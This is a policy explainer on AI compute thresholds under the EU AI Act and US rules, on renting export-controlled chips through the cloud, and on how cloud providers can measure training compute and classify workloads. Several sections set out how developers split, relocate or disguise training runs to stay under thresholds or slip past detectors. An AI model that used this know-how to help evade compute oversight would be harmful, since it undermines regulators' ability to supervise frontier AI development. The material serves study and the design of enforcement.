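# Monitoring compute below regulatory thresholds and renting controlled chips through cloud providers

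## Compute thresholds, rented chips and the ways around a rule

In AI policy, "compute" means both the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models and the amount of calculation those chips perform. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training one of the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Union and the United States have both set legal compute thresholds. A developer whose model crosses one takes on extra duties, such as notifying an authority or testing the model for dangerous abilities. US export controls also use computing power to determine which chips may go to which companies.

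A developer can avoid a compute threshold by splitting a training run into parts that each stay below it, or by training with a provider that the regulator cannot monitor. A company barred from buying advanced chips can rent them over the internet from a cloud provider. Regulators and cloud providers can respond in several ways, but each works against only some of these workarounds.

### Why regulators count operations

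Ideally, a legislator would regulate what a model can do, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, evaluators have no standard method, and a developer who knows which test decides the matter can train the model to do badly on it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, discusses these problems and argues that they are much less serious for a rule based on the number of operations used in training. That number is a single quantity, comparable across different hardware, and developers can estimate it from the model's design and the amount of training data before training starts.

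Developers have to estimate a model's training compute in advance anyway, because a large run ties up thousands of chips for weeks and they have to budget for it. The EU's AI Act relies on this. Under *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold, which may be well before training ends. The recital cites the upfront allocation of compute as a reason notification can come this early.

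Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that the company supplying the chips can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. They add that using more compute costs more, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

Compute thresholds assume that compute is related to risk. The assumption rests on scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction errors fall as developers spend more compute on training it. Models with fewer errors tend to have more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more ways to do harm. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these three correlations is perfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Some models that need little compute can also be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that MegaSyn, a drug-discovery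 tool, produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when researchers used it to find toxic molecules. Specialised biological models in general need far less compute than large language models.

Defenders of compute thresholds treat them only as a filter for picking out the few models that deserve closer scrutiny. Capability tests and a risk assessment then determine what the developer must do. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light and provisional duties, while burdensome and final ones should wait for a better measure. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks it creates, even though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform harmful.

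A harder objection is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier is a factor of ten below it after about twenty months. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it despite calls from experts and EU governments. The case for raising it is that too many harmless models now cross it. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that these improvements have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months.

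A regulator with the power to amend the threshold can answer these arguments against leaving any one number in place. It is less clear what a regulator can do about improvements made after the main training run. According to estimates collected in the same article, fine-tuning, better prompting and extra computation while the model answers can be worth as much as a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute, and they cost far less. A count of training operations becomes a weaker measure of a model's ability as more of that ability comes from these improvements.

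### The arithmetic of a training run

The total for a training run is a product of four numbers:

**training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds**

Peak speed is how fast a chip could run if it never had to wait for data or for other chips. Real workloads do have to wait, and utilisation is the share of the peak that they achieve. In Heim and Koessler's simplest case, which leaves out utilisation, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

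For a cluster, take 10,000 Nvidia H100s. The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, but it is the one that reporters used to convey the size of the latest US threshold, and their figures imply a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. Assume a utilisation of 40 percent and a run of 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

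The run ends just above 10^25. With a utilisation of 30 percent the same chips over the same month would reach only 7.8 × 10^24 and stay below it. Anyone who counts from the outside therefore needs a good figure for utilisation, which is the one factor that a rental bill does not contain. (Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so the bill gives chips and time together, and the type of chip gives the peak.)

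The cost is small compared with the budgets of large AI companies. The 7.2 million chip-hours in the example come to about $13 million at $1.80 an hour, a rental price that Heim and Koessler assume but call optimistic. Their estimate is lower, at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. By the same arithmetic, that would require a utilisation of around 70 percent. Neither estimate includes staff or the experiments before the final run.

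### Totals over time and power at one time

A *training threshold* applies to the total computation used over a training run, so even a small cluster will cross it if it runs for long enough. A *capacity threshold* applies to the computing power available at one time, regardless of how it is used. An inspector needs only a list of chips to apply a capacity threshold, but the list doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions with a finished one.

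Thresholds for trained models and thresholds for hardware are easy to confuse because both are called compute thresholds, and one legal text can contain both. Heim and Koessler note that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set thresholds for trained models and also required reports on computing clusters above a certain number of operations per second.

The US export rule of November 2026 uses a capacity threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP): peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, summed across the chips in a group. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to the maximum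 processing power of about 750 H100s or H200s. At 40 percent utilisation, 750 such chips would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a customer could cross the EU's training threshold while staying just under the US capacity threshold.

The table gives the main EU and US federal thresholds as of late November 2026. The EU entry follows the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, with dates from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The export rule's threshold comes from National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and its effective date comes from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

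| Rule | Line | Kind | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Training | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk; the developer must notify, evaluate, report incidents and secure the model | In force; duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| BIS rule on remote access | Access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for certain foreign companies | Capacity | Chips for the data center need a US license | In force since 19 November 2026 |
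| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Training | The developer had to report to the US government | **Revoked** |
| Executive Order 14110, biological models | More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Training | As above | **Revoked** |

The EU's 10^25 threshold is a provisional presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can amend the number. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes the figure as an initial threshold and calls for capability benchmarks to supplement it. Laws differ on what counts toward the total, for instance whether fine-tuning is included.

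### Who owns the chips and who runs the software

Many developers of large models rent the chips they train on. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, attribute this to the high cost of building a data center with tens of thousands of AI chips. Under this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the cloud provider owns or controls the processors, storage and networks, keeps them running and bills the customer. The customer installs its own software and decides what the machines compute.

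That division of control separates IaaS from a service such as a chatbot, where the customer uses a finished model and does not control the hardware. Some services fall in between, offering ready-made development tools on top of the hardware. Heim and colleagues include these where the customer has enough freedom to decide what runs. They also include companies that supply chips only to themselves. Otherwise, an AI company with its own data centers could avoid oversight by declaring that it has no customers.

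An IaaS provider knows more than a regulator about what a developer is doing, but less than the developer. It has billing records and basic technical data on how heavily the hardware is used. It does not ordinarily see the customer's code or training data, and customers pay in part for that privacy. Heim and colleagues want regulators to rely on cloud providers as aviation and banking regulators already rely on airlines and banks, which keep records, verify identities and can turn customers away.

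A *reseller* buys computing capacity from a provider and sells it to its own customers. The owner of the chips has a contract with the reseller and may know nothing about who is using them. With several resellers in a row, the person who knows the user and the person who can read the hardware's meters may work for companies in different countries. For this reason, when Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on customers, it had to cover the foreign resellers of US cloud providers as well as the providers themselves.

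### Splitting a run

*Structuring* is a term from money-laundering law. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who breaks a large deposit into several smaller ones to avoid the report commits an offence, even if the money is honestly earned. For compute, structuring means splitting a workload across accounts, providers, companies or dates so that each part stays below a reporting threshold.

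A developer who splits a training run uses as much compute as before, but any one observer can see only part of it. Heim and Koessler claim that training compute is difficult to circumvent because a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. That is a good argument about developers who actually use less, but it doesn't apply to those who split a run.

The banking parallel is also imperfect in a way that helps the regulator. Ten small deposits are as useful to a launderer as one large one, whereas the parts of a training run are of little use until somebody combines them into one model. If the law counts all the compute that went into that model, splitting the work does not release its developer from any duty and only makes a breach harder to notice. The first response is therefore a rule that adds the parts together, using figures measured by the cloud provider. *The Role of Compute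 Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions a further proposal, *sub-threshold monitoring*, which means recording or reporting use below the level at which the main duties begin, so that someone notices a suspicious series of totals just under that level. For any of this to work across accounts, the provider has to know which accounts belong to the same customer, which requires identity checks.

### Moving a run

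A developer can also move a training run to another country without splitting it. Engineers in one country can remotely train a model in a data center in another, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that data centers and providers might relocate to places with lighter rules. Lowering the reporting threshold at home doesn't help in these cases, because the provider that holds the records has no duty to report to the home regulator, whatever the threshold.

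One remaining response is for a government to place the duty on the developer and attach it to the finished model, so that it applies wherever the chips are, though their location still affects the evidence available. The other is for governments to agree to impose the same requirements on their cloud providers and share what they learn. Heim and colleagues think their whole scheme depends on such an agreement, since strict oversight in one country alone would give developers a reason to train in another.

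### Renting what one may not buy

Export controls present a different problem, because getting around them requires neither splitting up computing work nor concealing it. US rules bar companies from receiving advanced AI chips if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. For several years, these companies could apparently rent computing time on the chips instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, as the controls tightened, data centers went up in Southeast Asia to supply Chinese companies with computing time on chips they could not lawfully buy.

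Lawyers call this *remote access*. The customer uses chips in someone else's data center but receives no chip, software or technology. This was a difficulty for the US government because export law had traditionally dealt with things that move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to its user and so falls outside the export regulations. BIS (2026) now presents its November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries.

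Counting training operations does very little to address the rental of controlled chips, because the US government objects to the customer having the computing power at all, however much any one model uses. The provider therefore needs to find out who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, including any customer behind a reseller, and then add up how much capacity it is renting at one time. Under some proposals, which would permit the rental but supervise it, the provider would also have to watch what the customer does with the chips.

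## What a threshold counts when training is split, outsourced or built on earlier models

A rule that adds up the parts of a split training run has to define which computation belongs to a model, and developers have no agreed standard for this. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model acquires general abilities from a large body of data. They leave out test runs and *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that follows on specially chosen data. A developer who counts this way can honestly report a total below a threshold, even if the model would cross it if test runs and fine-tuning were included.

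### The cumulative count in the EU

Article 51 of the AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the *cumulative* computation used to train a model. Under Recital 111, this includes computation for everything meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

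The Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. It considers a model to be the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through any later work by the developer or on its behalf, so splitting the work across dates or cloud providers does not change the total. If the number of chips varies, the developer can calculate the compute for each period separately and add up the results. All operations count equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers, whereas the US measure of chip performance multiplies by bit length.

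Some computation counts even though it trains nothing directly. Developers often use *synthetic data*, meaning text or other material that a model has generated. If the public cannot access the data, the developer should count the computation used to generate it, including any material that was discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computation for all 100. A developer who starts from an existing model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, also counts the computation used to train them.

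The Commission doesn't count computation used for evaluations and safety tests, failed experiments that produced only knowledge for the staff, or helper models that score a model's answers during training. It also excludes computation used for publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public material. The most important exclusion for thresholds applies to *distillation*, in which a developer uses an existing "teacher" model to help train a new "student" model. The computation used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total.

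Developers can estimate total training compute from chip use, with the formula given earlier, or from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many large language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate doesn't depend on whose chips were used, so a regulator who knows the parameter and token counts can compare it with rental records.

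The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer should document its assumptions. A developer whose true total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold could therefore report 8.5 × 10^24, which is under it, in good faith.

### Who has to do the counting

The AI Act places these duties on a model's "provider", meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The term does not refer to cloud providers. A company that pays a contractor to train a model is still responsible if it markets the result. When a consortium commissions a model, the European Commission usually holds the coordinator responsible, but it decides case by case and may hold the consortium itself responsible instead. The duties also apply to companies based outside the EU that place models on its market.

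A developer should estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer should notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below, the developer should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can fine it and can classify the model without a notice. The duties then date from when the model crossed the threshold, regardless of the missing notice.

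Renting the chips does not change any of this legally, but it can leave the regulator unable to get the evidence, because a cloud provider with no duty to notify under these rules then holds the independent record of the run. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) expect runs split across several cloud providers to be hard to detect unless the providers share information.

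The first enforcement steps were also aimed at developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties. A developer's answer about its training compute is much easier to check if someone else has also measured that compute.

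### Building on another company's model

When one company continues training another company's model, the European Commission treats the second company as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. It expects a change of that size to alter the model significantly, in ways the original developer could not foresee. The threshold scales with the original compute because processing the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model.

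The second company may not know how much compute the original took. Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold, for example, don't have to supply the technical documentation that other developers must prepare. If the second company can't find out or estimate the figure, the Commission bases the limit on modifications on a legal threshold instead. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose. The second company therefore has a good reason to find out the figure. If the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the known figure would allow modifications of up to 2 × 10^24, while the substitute allows only about 3.3 × 10^22, a sixtieth as much.

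According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then they need to document only their changes and new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the modified model also counts as a systemic-risk model, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. The guidelines do not settle whether several smaller modifications count together as one large one, even though the test depends on size.

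### California, New York and the former US order

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. The law requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for violations (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026).

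New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and later fine-tuning appears to count toward the threshold the same way.

Executive Order 14110 was much vaguer. It covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and did not mention fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, concluded that nobody could tell whether fine-tuning counted. The Commerce Department was supposed to define the technical conditions but had not done so by the end of 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

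California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have treated a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a newly regulated model, but apparently only if the original had already passed 10^26. If so, a developer could have kept the first stage below the threshold and trained well past it in a second stage without being regulated. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 now adds together the compute from both stages.

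### One base model, two training runs

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP on one cloud provider's chips and then continues with 5 × 10^24 on another's. In the EU, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 puts the model over the threshold, even though neither provider saw a run that crossed it. If the developer planned both stages from the start, it should notify the Commission before the first one. If it decided on the second stage later, it has two weeks to do so after it knows the total will cross the threshold.

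If a different company does the second stage, its 5 × 10^24 FLOP are 83 percent of the original compute. That is more than a third, so the company becomes the provider of the modified model. Because it started from existing weights, it must also count the 6 × 10^24 FLOP used to train them. The Commission does not discuss this exact case, but under its rules the second company has a model of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and must notify, while the first company's model stays below the threshold.

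If the second company instead uses the base model only as a teacher for a new model, the teacher's 6 × 10^24 FLOP do not count toward the new model's total. That total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP plus the compute used to generate any non-public training data. The new model probably stays below the threshold, although the Commission could still designate it based on its capabilities.

This example falls below the American thresholds. Multiplying its figures by ten, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, shows how the thresholds' counting rules differ.

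| Rule | Original example | Ten times larger, one developer | Ten times larger, a second developer continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above the threshold | Above from the first run | Both the original and the modified model are above |
| California SB 53 | Below | Above | The model is above, but perhaps neither developer is covered |
| New York RAISE Act | Below | Probably above | Probably as in California |
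| Executive Order 14110 (**revoked**) | Below | Unclear | Unclear |
| California SB 1047 (**vetoed**) | Below | Apparently below | Apparently below |

The result for California is uncertain because the state defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. In the enlarged example, the first company used 6 × 10^25 operations and the second used 5 × 10^25. Under that definition, the model could exceed 10^26 operations without either company having a frontier developer's duties. The EU's one-third test avoids this by making the second company responsible for the modified model.

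### Techniques that reduce the count

Even if a rule counts the computation used in every stage, some techniques let a developer reach the same capability with less of it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four kinds of these techniques and propose a change to the law for each. The Commission's guidelines, published after they wrote, have settled some of their questions about the EU.

Fine-tuning is the easiest case to deal with. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. One proposal is for US law to count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one round or over several, so that regulators do not pursue all of it. The developer would have to report passing that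 level.

They derive the 15 percent from a scaling law for language models. Prediction error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2 percent before anyone can be confident it is real. Under the scaling law that takes 14.4 percent more compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is the smallest detectable change in a model's average error, which is a poor guide to the smallest dangerous change. The same paper cites a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks using between 0.1 and 1 percent of the pre-training compute. The EU's rule for a single developer counts all fine-tuning, so no one has to pick a percentage. This adds little to most totals because most fine-tuning uses so little compute.

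*Model reuse* covers distillation and two related techniques in which a trained system helps train a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, but their evidence is mixed. In one experiment, a new system matched a conventionally trained one in 9.58 times fewer steps, but the best distilled language models in their comparison saved 60 percent, a factor of only 2.5. Some of their other examples concern model size rather than training compute.

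One proposal is to cover every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for models built by reuse, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The Commission later chose to leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total, so most of this gap remains in the EU. A small part is closed because the compute a teacher uses to generate non-public data for the student does count.

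In *model expansion*, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains it further. The EU counts the compute from both stages of training because the new model starts from existing weights. But the expanded model may still need 20 to 76 percent less compute than an equally capable model trained from scratch, so it can stay below the threshold even when both stages are counted. One proposal would lower the EU's threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to account for the largest savings.

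The remaining technique shifts computation from training to *inference*, the work a model does to answer a request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, it can replace a larger increase. They want the law to convert the extra inference into equivalent training compute and add it to the total, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might count as one trained with 10^26. They admit that the conversion varies between tasks, and that the technique may be uneconomic because the developer pays for the extra compute with every answer. None of the rules in the table counts this computation.

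### What a regulator would need to enforce a wider count

A clearer definition has some effect even without monitoring, because companies that intend to obey the law will count what it requires, and those that don't can no longer claim that the rule was ambiguous. Pistillo and Villalobos also argue that enforcement would be practical because few organisations are involved. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 had trained a model above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. That argument has since weakened, given that Bertuzzi expected tens more models to pass the EU's threshold in 2026.

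Of these proposals, the one on fine-tuning is the easiest to check against cloud records if a developer gives false figures. Fine-tuning on rented chips appears on a bill, and a regulator could add up the bills from every cloud provider the developer used. The sum would differ from the legal total because it would include evaluations, failed experiments and work on other models, which the developer is allowed to leave out. A developer who rented enough chips for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could truthfully report a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A rental total below the threshold is good evidence that the model stayed below it, but a total above the threshold is only a reason for the regulator to ask questions.

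To enforce the proposed rules on reuse and expansion, a regulator would have to know that a teacher model existed, or that a larger model was expanded from a smaller one. Cloud bills don't contain this information. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge the difficulty in the case of a powerful teacher that its developer never releases, where much depends on whether authorities check models that stay inside the company. The regulator would need access to the developer's training records and staff as well as measurements from the cloud.

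A regulator that relies on cloud providers to measure compute also needs to know which data centers to ask. Rahman concludes that developers could do very large training runs on dispersed hardware, and that rules on models therefore need to be combined with registration of computing clusters and other means of detection.

For inference, the relevant figure is the computation spent on each answer, which can change daily after the model's release. A cloud provider ordinarily cannot tell how many requests its chips are answering, so the regulator would have to keep getting the computation per answer from the developer for as long as the model was in use.

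## What a cloud provider can measure about a customer's training

Suppose a developer rents 6,000 Nvidia H100s from one cloud provider for 60 days, trains a model on them and tells a regulator that training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The provider never saw the model, but it knows a good deal about what its machines did during those 60 days, mostly because it needs that information to bill correctly and to notice when something breaks.

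### What the provider already records

The bill shows the type of chip, the chip-hours, and which data center the customer used. Providers bill on-demand machines in periods as short as a second, and reserved machines by the day or month. A customer can hardly falsify these records, since the provider allocates the machines. Their main weakness is that a reserved chip appears on the bill even when it sits idle.

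Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Inside the cluster, they track power draw and the traffic between servers to find faults. After six interviews with commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024, Heim and colleagues concluded that providers often already collect this kind of operations data. Some also take readings inside each server, such as how busy each chip is and how fast it moves data to and from its memory.

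Whether a provider can take those readings depends on the type of rental. Normally the provider runs its own software, called a hypervisor, underneath the customer's and can measure from there. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer is responsible for all the software on the server. The provider can still take the coarser measurements because it controls the network and supplies the electricity.

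In the example, the provider can establish that 6,000 chips were heavily used for two months. It can't see the customer's code, data or model weights, so it doesn't know how many parameters the model has or how many tokens it trained on, and can't use those figures to estimate the total training compute. It also can't tell directly whether the chips trained one model or six.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

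The rental comes to 8.64 million chip-hours. With a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, the most these chips could have done is:

6,000 × 10^15 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The real total depends on utilisation, which has no well-established default. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggested 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other models, but said they were unsure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed how training compute has grown.

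Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, and an H100 can perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The EU's count ignores bit length, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers can reach the threshold roughly twice as fast on the same chips. The table uses 25 percent for low utilisation and 45 percent for high utilisation.

| Number format | Total at 25% utilisation | Total at 45% utilisation |
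|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.8 × 10^24 (below 10^25) | 1.4 × 10^25 (above) |
| 8-bit | 1.6 × 10^25 (above) | 2.8 × 10^25 (above) |

If the provider knows that the customer used 16-bit numbers, the two estimates fall on either side of the EU's threshold. The run crosses that threshold at a utilisation of about 32 percent. A guess of 35 percent would be wrong by at most 29 percent of the guess across this range, which is close to the error the European Commission tolerates in a developer's own estimate. If the provider doesn't know the number format, the highest estimate is 3.6 times the lowest. This gap probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because developers tend to use 8-bit numbers for only part of the work.

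A regulator can sometimes tell from a customer's bill alone whether it trained a model with 10^25 operations. With 16-bit numbers and the same range of utilisation, a customer that rented fewer than 6.2 million H100-hours can't have reached that threshold, and one that used more than 11.1 million on a single model must have crossed it. Between those figures, the bill is inconclusive. If 8-bit training is possible, the lower figure drops to 3.1 million hours, or about 4,300 H100s for a month.

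A provider's estimate of a customer's compute also depends on the peak speed assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation, which implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. With the peak of 10^15 used here, the same rental yields 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A rule that asks providers for estimates would therefore have to specify which peak to use for each chip and number format. Otherwise, two honest providers could report very different totals for identical rentals.

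### Replacing the guess with a measurement

The obvious remedy is to measure utilisation, but the "GPU utilisation" that a chip's standard software displays is only the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. A chip can show 100 percent while running at a third of its peak speed.

Chips also contain performance counters, which record quantities such as the number of instructions executed, and these come much closer to what a regulator wants. But some tools for reading them slow a workload too much for a provider to run them constantly on customers' jobs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a monitoring scheme based on a detailed profiler that added between 1,200 and 5,300 percent to a workload's running time.

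Power draw is easier to collect, although it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations. It works better combined with other signals. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes an estimator that uses power draw, memory traffic and the traffic between chips. The estimator was calibrated on sample language-model training runs in 88 configurations, and its median error was 10.4 percent on runs not used in calibration. In the example, an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 operations with an error of that size would place the run above the threshold, which the bill alone could not do.

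The author also tested workloads designed to mislead the estimator. For these, the median error rose to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP look like one of 10^25 FLOP.

Even a perfect count of the operations the chips performed could differ from the developer's figure, because chips often repeat calculations during training when storing the earlier results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP while the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The provider's counters include the repeated calculations, which a developer leaves out when working out the total from the model's design. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the design when it has enough information, because estimates from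 hardware usually need an assumption about utilisation, but a provider can rarely use this method.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose an audit based on this arithmetic in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, and they think the United States could introduce it within about a year. The provider would gather its allocation logs and bills for each customer, apply the formula and check the result against the total chip-hours billed. Where it had no measured utilisation, it would use a default value or infer utilisation from power draw. It would then report the totals twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, which seems fair given the size of the errors. A default value at least makes reports comparable, even if it is wrong for a particular customer.

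### Telling training from other work

In the example, the developer might answer that a third of the chips spent the two months running a chatbot. If so, that computation doesn't count toward the new model's total. *Workload classification* is the attempt to check such a claim from the outside by distinguishing training, inference and other uses of the chips, such as scientific simulation.

A cloud provider may be able to recognize training because it repeats a distinctive cycle. The model processes a batch of data, works backwards through the same calculation to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, and inference doesn't need it. In a large run, thousands of chips go through this cycle together and pause to exchange results. Heim and colleagues therefore expect large-scale training to show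 up as tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to the outside world. A chatbot's load, by contrast, depends on when users send requests.

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best evidence came from a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads collected at MIT. Classifiers trained on it could identify which of ten model designs an AI workload used with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues were cautious about this result because researchers had mostly run the labelled workloads themselves, on few types of hardware, and because even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator.

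Rahman and Tajdari tested more directly whether a chip is training a model, which is the question that matters to a regulator. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They did not look at code, data or weights. Their 1,404 runs covered nine chip models and included inference, physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier using these readings was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook 3.06 percent of the non-training workloads for training. A classifier trained on readings from one kind of data-center chip was more than 90 percent accurate on another, but one trained on readings from consumer chips was often little use for recognising workloads on data-center chips.

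Because large training runs are rare, even a false-positive rate of 3 percent can make most flags wrong. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 workloads, of which ten are training runs. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 30 other customers, so three out of four flags will be wrong. Heim and colleagues propose filtering by size first. Very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and the provider can ask each of them to declare what the chips are for, run the classifier as a check, and follow up when the result doesn't match the declaration.

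Accuracy also falls when a customer tries to disguise the work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises, each time withholding one family from the classifier's training data. On the hardest workloads, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 percent. The classifier still detected at least 99.6 percent of the training runs that used several chips, which is encouraging because every run near a legal threshold uses thousands. But their largest machines had eight chips, all their experiments together took about 117 chip-hours, and nobody has shown that the figures hold for a run of 8 million chip-hours.

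### When the provider's own readings are in doubt

A cloud provider can generally trust readings from its own machines. A regulator has less reason to trust them if the provider and the developer are the same company, because the company's software produces the readings and could report false ones. Two recent studies look at electrical measurements that a regulator could take with its own equipment.

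Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings, even for language models that were not in the classifier's training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training, testing each on a classifier that had been trained on the other three. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 percent. The results are strong for one chip, but a regulator can't put a probe on each of 6,000 chips.

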